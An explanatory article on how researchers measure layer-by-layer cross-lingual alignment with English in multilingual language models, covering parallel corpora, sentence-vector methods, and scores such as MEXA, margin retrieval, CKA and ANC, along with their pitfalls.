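# Layer-by-layer alignment with English as a measure of how well a language model represents each language

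## What it means to compare languages inside a language model

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages using one set of learned numbers, called weights. It represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages may have similar or quite different vectors, and researchers call the degree of similarity cross-lingual alignment. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in defining it as "the similar representation of similar meanings regardless of the language". This is unrelated to the other common use of "alignment" in writing about AI, which refers to whether a model acts in accordance with human values.

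Most studies of large models measure alignment with English, because most of the training text is in English. To measure this for Swahili, a researcher runs Swahili sentences and their English translations through the model and compares the resulting vectors. The model produces a new set of vectors at each layer, so the comparison gives one score per layer. The scores from first layer to last make up the alignment profile of Swahili in that model. Some researchers now use such scores to estimate how capable a model is in a language, which raises the question of how well they measure that ability.

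### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and XLM-R, an older model built to be multilingual, has 250,000. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language that contributed little to the vocabulary may be split into many.

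The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vector a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained a family of small models with 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. In one of these models, a 10-token sentence has 160 hidden states, and a 14-token translation of it has 224. Comparing the two sentences therefore requires a way to reduce each one to a single vector per layer, called its sentence representation.

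Encoder and decoder models differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In an encoder such as BERT or XLM-R, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it, and developers train the model to fill in hidden words. In a decoder such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, because the model is trained to predict the next token and seeing later tokens would give the answer away. In the sentence "The bank was steep", an encoder's hidden state for "bank" can already reflect the word "steep" and so represent a riverbank. In a decoder, the riverbank sense can emerge only at the end of the sentence, when the model reaches "steep".

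In a decoder, hidden states late in a sentence carry more of its meaning. This matters when comparing languages because they order their words differently. Older research is also limited in what it can settle about today's chat models, which are decoders, because most work on cross-lingual alignment used encoders. Al Ali and colleagues found only a limited number of recent papers on decoders, and none that related alignment to translation quality.

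### Text that exists in many languages

The comparison uses parallel sentences, which are translations of one another in different languages. Most of them come from two collections.

FLORES-200 comes from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine-translation project at Meta. Professionals translated the same 3,001 English sentences into more than 200 languages, and native speakers reviewed the results. The sentences were taken from Wikinews, the children's site Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. The usual count of 204 treats each combination of language and writing system separately, so Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters count as two. The collection is now called FLORES+, and researchers have added languages such as Erzya and Tuvan.

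The translations vary in quality. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, to check the first 50 sentences. The Japanese checker passed 34 and the Jinghpaw checker passed one. In Jinghpaw, a sentence in which police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement had become a request to organise the houses that blocked the way. The original project claimed a quality score above 90%. Taguchi and colleagues had to reconstruct the formula, and got between 40% and 76% with one version and between 71% and 94% with a more lenient one. This is a small test, but such translation errors would distort alignment scores. If the Jinghpaw sentence does not mean the same as the English one, a good model should give them different vectors, and the low score will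 look like a weakness of the model.

The parallel Bible corpus covers far more languages. Mayer and Cysouw (2014), in *Creating a Massively Parallel Bible Corpus*, gathered 994 translations under 837 language codes, and by the time of *ParCourE* (2021), a tool for exploring the corpus, it covered 1,334 languages. Sentences can be matched by chapter and verse number because translators mostly keep the numbering, though some merge two verses into one. Some translations cover only a small part of the book. The text for Wedau, a language of Papua New Guinea, has 677 verses, compared with more than 31,000 in the King James Version.

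The Bible is also unusual test material. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) trained translation models on Bible text in about 1,600 languages, and in *Omnilingual MT* they warn of its narrow subject matter and old, formal style. Some translations use a spelling that speakers have since abandoned, and Arabic Bibles often print vowel marks that everyday Arabic leaves out. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, searched a large open training corpus and found exact Bible sentences in 92 times as many documents as exact FLORES sentences. A model may therefore have memorised a famous English verse, and its hidden states may then reflect recall of the next word more than the meaning of the verse.

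To find out whether alignment goes with ability, researchers also need to test ability in many languages, and they usually use Belebele. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 short passages, and human translators put them into 122 language variants, covering 115 languages, a few of them in two scripts. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The questions require careful reading but no outside knowledge. A simple classifier that ignored word order scored 28%. The smallest Llama 1 model averaged 27.7% across the 122 variants, so in most of them it did little better than guessing.

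Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200. A study that measures alignment on FLORES sentences and ability on Belebele therefore uses the same pool of news, travel writing and children's articles for both, and a bad translation can lower both scores. Some of the agreement between the scores may come from the shared text.

### Four meanings of "well represented"

Saying that a language is well represented in a model can mean that it had a large share of the training text, that the tokeniser handles it efficiently, that the model performs well in it, or that its hidden states lie close to those of English. All four tend to be true of French and German, so the meanings are easy to confuse. For most other languages, some are true and others are not.

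A language's share of the training text is the simplest measure to define, but it is often impossible to find out. Meta published the figures for Llama 2, in which English made up 89.7% of the text, German came next among identified languages with 0.17%, and only 27 languages exceeded 0.005%. Hindi, Greek and Arabic were not among them. Yet when Bandarkar and colleagues tested the largest Llama 2 model on Belebele, it scored 50% or more, at least twice the rate of guessing, in 47 of the 122 variants. Some languages with almost no training text of their own evidently benefit from what the model learned in others, which is called cross-lingual transfer. A more balanced mix of training languages still matters a great deal. XLM-R, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, reached 50% in 79 variants, although it trailed Llama 2 in English by 76% to 91%. The comparison was not quite even,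 because XLM-R had extra training on English reading questions, while Llama 2 had only five worked examples in its prompt.

A tokeniser is efficient for a language when it uses few tokens per sentence, usually because a good part of its vocabulary serves that language. If a sentence takes twice as many tokens, the same number of training tokens covers half as much text. Efficient tokenisation is different from alignment, though. The tokeniser of Llama 1 cuts Arabic script into little more than single characters, yet Kargaran and colleagues found Arabic in its own script better aligned with English than Arabic in Latin letters. Experiments by von Rad and colleagues also support the distinction. Giving a language more of the vocabulary raised its alignment with English in the early and middle layers, but barely changed how much it benefited from training alongside English.

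Speakers of a language care how well a model performs tasks in it, and that depends on the task. Alastruey and colleagues report that many models can interpret languages with little support but cannot write them. Their own system translates from about 1,600 languages with some success, but into only about 1,200. A multiple-choice reading test measures only how well a model interprets a language.

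Unlike the other three, closeness to English in the hidden states is a geometric measure. It describes the position of one set of vectors relative to another, so there are no right or wrong answers. It also describes a pair of languages, so a model with poor English could in principle align Swahili with English very well and be useless in both.

Some researchers claim that a language's closeness to English inside a model can serve as a proxy for task performance. Kargaran and colleagues support this claim with their MEXA score, which measures how often a sentence and its translation are each other's nearest match. Across nine models and three multiple-choice tests, the score's average correlation with performance was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Kargaran and colleagues reason that because English dominates training, a model may acquire most of its abilities through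 English, and perhaps even work through English internally. If so, it can apply those abilities to another language only to the extent that it gives that language's sentences vectors similar to those of their English translations. They describe the result as a rough estimate that cannot replace actual tests. Al Ali and colleagues make a stronger claim, writing that alignment scores "can reliably predict" performance without the need to run the task.

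### Why researchers want a stand-in

Testing a model directly in hundreds of languages is slow and expensive, and for most languages nobody has done it. Many standard tests cover between 7 and 31 languages. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has 15, and a machine-translated version of the knowledge test MMLU has 31. Among broader collections, *MuBench* (2025) covers 61 languages, and *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) lists an earlier suite, MEGAVERSE, with 83. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, is one of the widest recent efforts, with 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote and checked its questions by hand. On the part of the test that is the same in every language, the best commercial model's accuracy differed by 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages, a gap that testing only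 a handful of languages would not have shown.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks that together cover 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests in a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest resources typically had tests in one to three, most often translation or classifying texts by topic or sentiment. The paper reports that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but its own count, 48 of 219, is 22%. More than half of the benchmark material is translated from English.

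Parallel text is far more plentiful than test questions. Kargaran and colleagues assembled 103 Bible verses in each of 1,401 pairings of language and script, and for FLORES they used just the first 100 sentences per language. The method takes little computation, and no one has to write questions or agree on an answer key. But it has the least support in the languages where a substitute for testing would be most useful. Only about 100 of the 1,401 pairings also appear in Belebele, so Belebele can't be used to check whether the method works for the other 1,300 or so.

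Computing an alignment profile also requires access to the model's weights, because researchers must extract the hidden states at every layer. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, which the public can download. Outsiders can use a closed model such as GPT-4 only through a service that returns text, so they cannot apply the method to it. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could run the method privately and publish the scores.

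Outsiders know little about the languages closed models were trained and tested on. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that developers disclosed the mix of languages in the training text for none of the eight closed models, but for 60% of the open-weight ones. Developers listed the languages they had tested for only one of the eight closed models. The published evidence on alignment comes from open models, most of them modest in size. Eight of the nine models in the MEXA study have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the ninth has 70 billion, while Al Ali and colleagues used versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 with 12 to 14 billion.

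## How alignment with English is calculated at each layer

Studies of alignment differ in how they combine a sentence's hidden states into one vector, how they compare the vectors at each layer, and how they reduce the layer-by-layer results to a single number. Al Ali and colleagues compared 27 versions of the calculation. Twenty-five of these came from combining five ways of making a sentence vector with five similarity measures. The other two used a measure applied to only one kind of vector and a measure that needs only the tokeniser.

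### One vector per sentence

The plain mean averages the hidden states of a sentence's tokens at one layer. It suits encoders, and *mPLM-Sim* (2023), a study of how similar languages are inside multilingual models, uses it for them. It suits decoders less well because they process text from left to right. In "The bank was steep", the hidden state of "The" holds almost nothing about the rest of the sentence, yet it makes up a quarter of the mean.

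Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, a paper on using decoders for search, proposed a position-weighted mean to correct for this. In a sentence of T tokens, the token at position t gets the weight

w(t) = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

and the sentence vector is the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight. If the four words of the example are four tokens, they get the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a sentence of ten tokens, the last counts ten times as much as the first, and the second half of the sentence gets 73% of the total weight.

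Muennighoff tested the weighted mean on English tasks, after training the models further so that similar sentences would get similar vectors. The weighted mean did better than both the plain mean and the last token in a model with 125 million parameters, and its lead over the plain mean grew in a model ten times larger. Studies of cross-lingual alignment usually apply the weighted mean to models without that extra training, so this evidence supports their choice only indirectly.

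Word order also affects the sentence vector, because later tokens get larger weights. Japanese puts the verb at the end, so the verb counts for more in a Japanese sentence vector than in its English counterpart. The difference is probably smaller than the weights alone imply, because the hidden states of later tokens also contain information about earlier words.

The last token's hidden state is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence, and some researchers use it alone, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) do in *Language Ranker*, a method for ranking languages by how well a model handles them. However, a decoder uses this state to predict the next token, and what follows a full stop may have little to do with the sentence's meaning. The state may also have lost information from early words. A weighted mean depends less on any one token, so Kargaran and colleagues consider it safer for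 text that a model may have memorised, such as the Bible.

To make the next word informative, researchers put the sentence into an English prompt, *This sentence: "…" means in one word:*. They take the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce a one-word summary. The prompt stays in English even when the sentence is in Swahili, so the vector partly reflects how well the model handles Swahili inside an English request, which is itself a kind of alignment with English. Avoiding this would require a human translation of the prompt into every language.

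Al Ali and colleagues devised a version without English. For each language, they take the first five entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, that have a description of at least ten characters. They use these in a few-shot prompt, which shows the task through a few examples instead of an instruction. The prompt gives each description followed by the name of the thing described, and then the test sentence as though it were a sixth description. The hidden state just before the model names the sixth thing becomes the sentence vector. The descriptions vary in quality and may cover different things in different languages, so the examples may account for some of the difference between two languages' scores.

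### Average cosine similarity and the MEXA score

The usual way to compare two sentence vectors x and y is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

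The simplest alignment score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of translations. Li and colleagues computed it for 94 languages, using 2,000 sentence pairs for each. In Llama 2, French scored 0.737, German 0.723, Chinese 0.552, Urdu 0.275 and Kannada 0.236.

These averages leave out all the pairs that are not translations. In many models even unrelated sentences have similar vectors, because the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. A high average may therefore mean little. Consider three Swahili sentences and their English translations, with these cosines at some layer:

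| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The translation pairs lie on the diagonal. Their average cosine of 0.87 looks like strong alignment, even though Swahili 2 is closer to English 1 than to its own translation, and English 3 is closer to both wrong Swahili sentences than to the right one.

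The MEXA score counts the pairs that pass a stricter test. Write c(i, j) for the cosine between Swahili sentence i and English sentence j. Pair i succeeds if c(i, i) is greater than every other number in row i and column i, and the score is the share of pairs that succeed:

MEXA = (number of i for which c(i, i) > c(i, j) and c(i, i) > c(j, i) for all j ≠ i) / n

In the table, pair 1 fails because 0.91 in its column exceeds 0.90. Pair 2 fails because 0.91 in its row exceeds 0.89, and pair 3 fails because 0.85 in its column exceeds 0.82. The MEXA score is therefore 0.

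Suppose another language has 0.40, 0.35 and 0.42 on the diagonal and less than 0.2 everywhere else. Its average cosine on the diagonal is 0.39, less than half the previous language's, but its MEXA score is 1 because every sentence is closest to its own translation. The two measures therefore rank the languages in opposite orders.

MEXA depends only on the order of the cosines within rows and columns, so it is not affected if all of them are high or all are low. This is its advantage over the average cosine, but it also discards information, since a pair whose cosine is the highest in its row and column by 0.001 counts as much as one that is highest by 0.5. In the table, the three pairs fail by only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so small changes in the vectors could move the score far from 0.

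### How high a score could come from chance

If the n × n table were filled with random numbers, the average MEXA score would be 1/(2n − 1). A pair succeeds if its diagonal entry is the largest in its row and column, which together hold 2n − 1 entries, and each of these is equally likely to be the largest. With 100 sentences, this is 1/199, or about 0.005.

If each pair succeeds or fails independently of the others, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of at least k successes is

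P = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1, with p = 1/(2n − 1)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For five or more successes out of 100, Kargaran and colleagues get a probability of 0.00016.

Any two pairs share two entries of the table, so the success of one makes the success of the other slightly more likely. For 100 sentences, the probability that both succeed is 199/198 times what it would be if the pairs were independent, a negligible difference.

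The assumption that real cosines behave like random numbers is more doubtful, because all the entries in a row come from the same Swahili vector and so tend to be high or low together. A second calculation avoids this assumption by keeping the real table and matching the Swahili sentences to the English ones at random. Each row has at most one entry that is the largest in both its row and its column, so the table has at most n such entries, and each has a 1 in n chance of falling on a matched pair. The expected number of successes is therefore at most one, whatever the cosines are. For 100 sentences, the probability of five or more successes is at most about 0.004. That is more than twenty times the binomial figure, but a score of 0.05 would still rarely occur by chance.

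With either calculation, a translation may match its English sentence only because the two share names and digits.

The score is also imprecise, even though its chance level is low. If a language would score 0.60 on an unlimited supply of similar sentences, its score on 100 of them will typically be off by about 0.05, and about one time in twenty by more than 0.10. A gap of 0.05 between two languages may therefore come from the choice of sentences. The number of sentences also affects the score, because each added sentence is another possible wrong match. MEXA scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same parallel text and the same settings.

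### Retrieval with a margin

MEXA is one of several measures that count how often the nearest sentence in the other language is the correct translation. Researchers developed such measures for bitext mining, the search for translations in large collections of text, and many of them work in only one direction. In the table above, the nearest English sentence is the correct translation for two of the three Swahili sentences, but the nearest Swahili sentence is the correct translation for only one of the three English sentences. MEXA counts a pair only if it matches in both directions, and no pair in the table does.

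Raw cosines are unreliable for bitext mining because some sentences have high cosines with almost every other sentence. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) gives the example of a French sentence listing farm products such as tea, rice and silk. Its nearest English sentence lists different crops, yet their cosine is 0.818. Another French sentence has a correct translation as its nearest neighbour, but their cosine is only 0.737. Ranking pairs by cosine would therefore place the wrong pair above the right one.

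What separates the two cases is the competition. The first sentence has four English neighbours between 0.808 and 0.818, while the correct translation of the second is far ahead of the runner-up at 0.499. Artetxe and Schwenk therefore compare each cosine with a local average, b:

b(x, y) = ½ × (average cosine of x with its k nearest neighbours in the other language + average cosine of y with its k nearest neighbours in the other language)

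The pair's score is then either the difference cos(x, y) − b or the ratio cos(x, y) / b. The number of neighbours was normally four.

The margin corrects one of the wrong matches in the Swahili table. The calculation uses two neighbours because there are only three sentences. English 3 has a cosine of 0.85 with Swahili 1 and 0.82 with Swahili 3, its real translation. But Swahili 1 has high cosines in general, so its pair with English 3 has a local average of 0.8675 and a difference score of −0.0175. The pair with Swahili 3 has a local average of 0.8275 and a score of −0.0075, so the correct translation now ranks first.

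Artetxe and Schwenk tested the method by mining sentence pairs from collections in which only 2–3% of the sentences were parallel. They measured F1, which combines the share of extracted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs found. For English and German, matching each sentence to its nearest neighbour by cosine gave an F1 score of 77.0, while the difference margin gave 94.4 and the ratio margin 94.8.

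*Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) calls this method xSIM and reports its error rate, the share of sentences matched to the wrong partner, on 1,012 FLORES sentences. Al Ali and colleagues instead use xSIM as an accuracy, so higher is better. Their printed formula also takes the neighbours from each sentence's own language instead of the other language, which would give a different local average. DALI, a related measure, applies retrieval to individual multiple-choice questions.

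Any retrieval score depends on how hard it is to tell the wrong candidates from the right one, and FLORES sentences are mostly about quite different things. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) note in *xSIM++* that for many languages the error rate soon reaches 0%, after which it cannot show further improvement. They therefore added altered copies of the 997 English sentences in the development set, changing a name or a number or reversing part of the meaning. For example, they changed "in good shape" to "in bad shape" in a copy of one sentence. This raised the number of English candidates to about 44,000.

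To see whether the harder test was better, they used different sentence encoders to mine translations in ten low-resource languages and trained 110 translation systems on the results. They checked how often each test gave the better score to the encoder that had led to the better translation system. The original xSIM did so 35% of the time and the harder version 72%. xSIM probably fell below 50% because ties counted as misses. Their encoders were trained to give translations similar vectors, so ordinary language models are less likely to reach a perfect score. A model with a MEXA score near 1 on FLORES could still confuse sentences that differ in one name or number.

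### Comparing arrangements and coordinates

The measures so far compare a Swahili vector directly with an English one. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each language's sentences are arranged relative to one another. If English sentence 1 is close to sentence 5 and far from sentence 9, and the same holds for their Swahili translations, the arrangements agree, even if the two languages occupy different regions of the vector space.

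To calculate CKA, put the English sentence vectors into a table X with one row per sentence and one column per coordinate, and the Swahili vectors into a table Y in the same order. Subtract from each column its average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the formula for the most common version, linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

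Here Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a table. A more intuitive way to get the same number is to start with two tables of dot products, one covering all pairs of English sentences and the other all pairs of Swahili sentences. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when each is read as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1.

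CKA stays the same if all the vectors of one language are rotated together or multiplied by the same number. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks trained from different random starting points can hold the same information in differently rotated coordinates. They rejected measures that also stay the same under any reversible linear transformation, such as stretching some coordinates and not others. They proved that such a measure gives the same result for any set of vectors with at least as many coordinates as there are sentences. With 997 FLORES sentences and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, it would give every language the same score.

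Like average cosine, CKA needs a baseline. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models each trained on a single language, for 36 language pairs. On FLORES, with position-weighted means, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78. When they shuffled one language's sentences so that the pairs were no longer translations, CKA still averaged 0.17. The baseline varies by language. At the middle layer, CKA between English and Tagalog was 0.84, and 0.25 after shuffling. Between English and Amharic it was 0.81, and 0.41 after shuffling. The raw scores are almost equal, but Tagalog is much further above its baseline.

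The same experiment shows that a high CKA is weak evidence of a shared space. The English and German models had separate weights and vocabularies, so coordinate 7 in one had no particular connection to coordinate 7 in the other. Likewise, English and Swahili could have a high CKA inside one multilingual model while using different directions, in which case computations that work on the English vectors might not work on the Swahili ones.

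Average neuron-wise correlation, or ANC, checks whether the coordinates themselves match. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing languages within a single model. Each coordinate, which they call a neuron, has one value per English sentence and one per Swahili sentence. Compute the correlation r between these two lists of values for each of the d coordinates, drop the minus signs, and average:

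ANC = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_d|) / d

Del and Fishel drop the signs because the next layer can undo a reversed sign with a negative weight. The formula that Al Ali and colleagues print for ANC keeps the signs, so the two versions may give different scores.

Del and Fishel developed ANC after CKA gave a puzzling result. They trained three encoders on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text that differed only in where the network rescales its hidden states. After further training on English inference questions, all three transferred about equally well, with 72% accuracy in French and 70–72% in Bulgarian. But in one of them, CKA between languages dropped to around zero from the middle layer onwards. In those layers, more than half of the English sentences still had their French translation as the nearest of 10,000 French candidates. A second training run from a different random start gave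 the same pattern. Del and Fishel suspected that the cause was the extra weight CKA gives to a few dominant directions, or its denominator, but did not establish which. ANC was high in these layers, which agrees with the transfer results. So a CKA near zero does not prove that languages are poorly aligned, although this evidence comes from one unusual architecture.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose three English sentences have the two-coordinate vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). In one imaginary model, the Swahili vectors are the English ones rotated by a quarter turn, which gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). In another, they are the English ones with 10 added to the first coordinate, which gives (11, 0), (10, 1) and (9, −1).

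| Swahili vectors | Average cosine | MEXA | CKA | ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English rotated by a quarter turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| English with 10 added to the first coordinate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Under rotation, every translation is at right angles to its original, and only CKA shows that the arrangement is intact. The ANC of 0.5 is uninformative here because, with three sentences, unrelated random values would average about 0.64. That chance level falls to about 0.08 with 100 sentences and about 0.03 with 997. Under the shift, CKA and ANC are perfect because they subtract averages first, while the cosine-based measures are low. If a model marks Swahili text by adding a constant to every Swahili vector, CKA and ANC will not detect it.

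CKA and ANC each give one score for a whole set of sentences, so they cannot show which sentences are well aligned. Cosine similarity and retrieval give a result for each sentence pair.

### From a profile to a single number

Measuring alignment at every layer gives a series of scores, which most studies reduce to one number so that they can rank languages or compare the result with test scores. Li and colleagues average layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 in every model, although these layers are relatively closer to the input in models with more layers. Kargaran and colleagues try both the mean and the maximum over all layers, and Al Ali and colleagues use the maximum.

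A language needs to be aligned through much of the model to have a high mean score, but a single well-aligned layer is enough for a high maximum. A language with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 across five layers has a mean of 0.26 and a maximum of 0.9. One with 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has a higher mean, 0.46, but a lower maximum, 0.5.

Taking the maximum over layers instead of the mean can change which model appears better aligned. In Kargaran and colleagues' results on FLORES, averaged over 116 languages, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters has a mean over layers of 0.51, compared with 0.41 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. With the maximum, Llama scores higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.72 for Gemma.

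Taking the maximum over layers also makes it more likely that a language scores high by chance. At a probability of 0.00016 per layer, a language with no real alignment has at most about a 0.005 probability of reaching a MEXA score of 0.05 in at least one layer of a 32-layer model. Over the 203 language labels of FLORES, that adds up to at most about one false positive on average, so this matters only for very low scores. The mean makes weakly aligned languages hard to tell apart, because many of their layers score close to 0.

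The resulting score does not measure how capable the model is in English. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an average maximum score of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for OLMo 1.7, a model of the same size trained on more heavily English text. But Llama 2 answered 48% of the English Belebele questions correctly and OLMo answered 77%. OLMo also did better in the other languages, with 36% correct against 30%. Kargaran and colleagues therefore multiply the alignment score by the model's accuracy in English. A language with a score of 0.70 in a model that gets 88% in English receives an adjusted score of 0.62.

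Adjusted MEXA scores come in several forms. A table of 203 FLORES languages combines the maximum over layers with English accuracy on Belebele. The public leaderboard of Kargaran and colleagues has scores based on the mean and on the maximum, adjusted with English results on different tasks. Its ARC-style scores use the mean over layers and English accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same language in the same model can therefore have quite different published scores. Because adjusted scores include a test result, they also don't purely measure how close the vectors are.

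## Why different measures give different answers

Measures of alignment can disagree about the same language in the same model. Researchers have tested the measures on real models and traced much of the disagreement to how the models spread out their vectors. The rest comes from the choice of sentence vector and test sentences.

### Crowded vectors and hubs

If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two unrelated sentences would have a cosine near 0. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) measured anisotropy, the departure from this evenness, as the average cosine between randomly paired sentences. At layer 8, this average was 0.92 in XLM-R and 0.73 in multilingual BERT, an encoder that Google trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages.

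An offset that all the vectors share can produce high cosines. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because both have a 10 in the first coordinate. Subtracting that 10 leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In XLM-R, a single coordinate, number 588 of 768, accounted for 0.77 of the average cosine of 0.92.

Anisotropy does not always come from a few extreme coordinates. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that multilingual BERT was highly anisotropic but had no such coordinates. Hämmerl and colleagues did find some, two of which contributed 0.39 and 0.16. The two teams used different versions of the model, and one studied single words while the other studied whole sentences.

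Crowding inflates cosines and also lowers retrieval scores. Hämmerl and colleagues searched for each sentence's translation among 1,000 candidates, in 36 languages paired with English. With the plain mean of XLM-R's hidden states, the nearest candidate was correct 50% of the time. Setting coordinate 588 to zero raised this to 53%, and setting 18 large coordinates to zero raised it to 60%. Whitening, which centres the vectors and rescales them so every direction has the same variance, raised it to 70%. None of these steps involved training, so the vectors already contained the information needed for the extra matches.

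A related correction, which removes the dominant directions, raised scores by more than 20 percentage points each for Arabic and Bengali and by about 5 for German. The uncorrected scores therefore exaggerated how far Arabic and Bengali lagged behind German. But anisotropy was only part of the problem. A version of XLM-R trained further on parallel sentences reached 85% without any correction.

Hubness, in which a few vectors are the nearest neighbours of many others, is a related problem. It can lower MEXA scores because a hub affects some cosines and not others. Kargaran and colleagues' argument that MEXA avoids hubness by not using the cosine values directly is therefore only partly right. If 99 of 100 Swahili sentences are slightly closer to one English hub than to their own translations, all 99 pairs fail and the score is at most 0.01, however close the translations are. The margin scores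 from bitext mining reduce this effect.

### Translations against unrelated sentences

Kargaran and colleagues tested how much the average cosine depends on whether the sentences are translations of each other. For each of 116 language labels, they computed the average cosine between English sentences and their translations, and then between English sentences and sentences that were not their translations. They did this for two models with 7 billion parameters, Gemma 1 and Llama 1, using the last token's hidden state and the same five layers as Li and colleagues.

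Across languages, the average cosine for translations and the average cosine for unrelated sentences had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1. The scores for unrelated sentences therefore account for 82% to 85% of the variation in the translation scores (the squared correlations). Languages score high mostly because all their vectors lie near the English ones, whatever the sentences mean. This is still information about the language, and the average cosine has some correlation with task results, though a weaker one than MEXA. But it is a poor measure of whether the model recognises that two particular sentences mean the same.

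The remedy is to compare every score with the score unrelated sentences would get. *ContraSim* (2023) uses this comparison to test similarity measures. Each measure scores the similarity between a batch of sentences and its translation, and between the same batch and ten randomly chosen batches. A good measure should give the translation the highest score, which would happen by chance one time in eleven.

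### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Early studies of multilingual BERT disagreed about whether its representations of different languages become more or less similar in deeper layers. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, found that the representations become less similar. They concluded that the model does not form an interlingua, a common representation of meaning for all languages, but divides its space by language in a pattern that resembles the family tree linguists draw.

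Their method was unusual in two ways. For the sentence vector, they used the hidden state of the marker token that BERT places at the start of every input, and they compared languages with a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted combination of the English coordinates and the weighted combination of, say, the French ones whose values correlate most strongly over the parallel sentences. It then finds the next-best pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Their variant, PWCCA, gives some pairs more weight than others in that average.

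Other researchers disagreed. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, split the model's vectors into a language-specific part and a language-neutral part, and found that the neutral part could be used to retrieve translations accurately. Muller and colleagues, using the plain mean and CKA, found low similarity in the first layers and higher similarity in deeper ones.

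Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reran both analyses on the same data, using 10,000 sentence pairs for English with each of Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French. The languages diverged with depth only when the analysis combined the marker token with PWCCA. Keeping the marker token but switching to CKA or another form of CCA made the languages converge. Keeping PWCCA but switching to the plain mean also made them converge, though less strongly.

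They then showed that the marker token is a poor sentence vector. In the first five layers, the cosine between marker tokens was close to 1 for both translations and random pairs, and an English sentence's nearest neighbour among 10,000 candidates was almost never its translation. The marker token did better in later layers but still trailed the plain mean by about 30 percentage points. BERT's training uses the marker token only at the last layer, to predict whether one sentence follows another, so it does little to make earlier layers store the sentence's meaning there. The high similarity that Singh and colleagues saw near the input was therefore not evidence of shared meaning.

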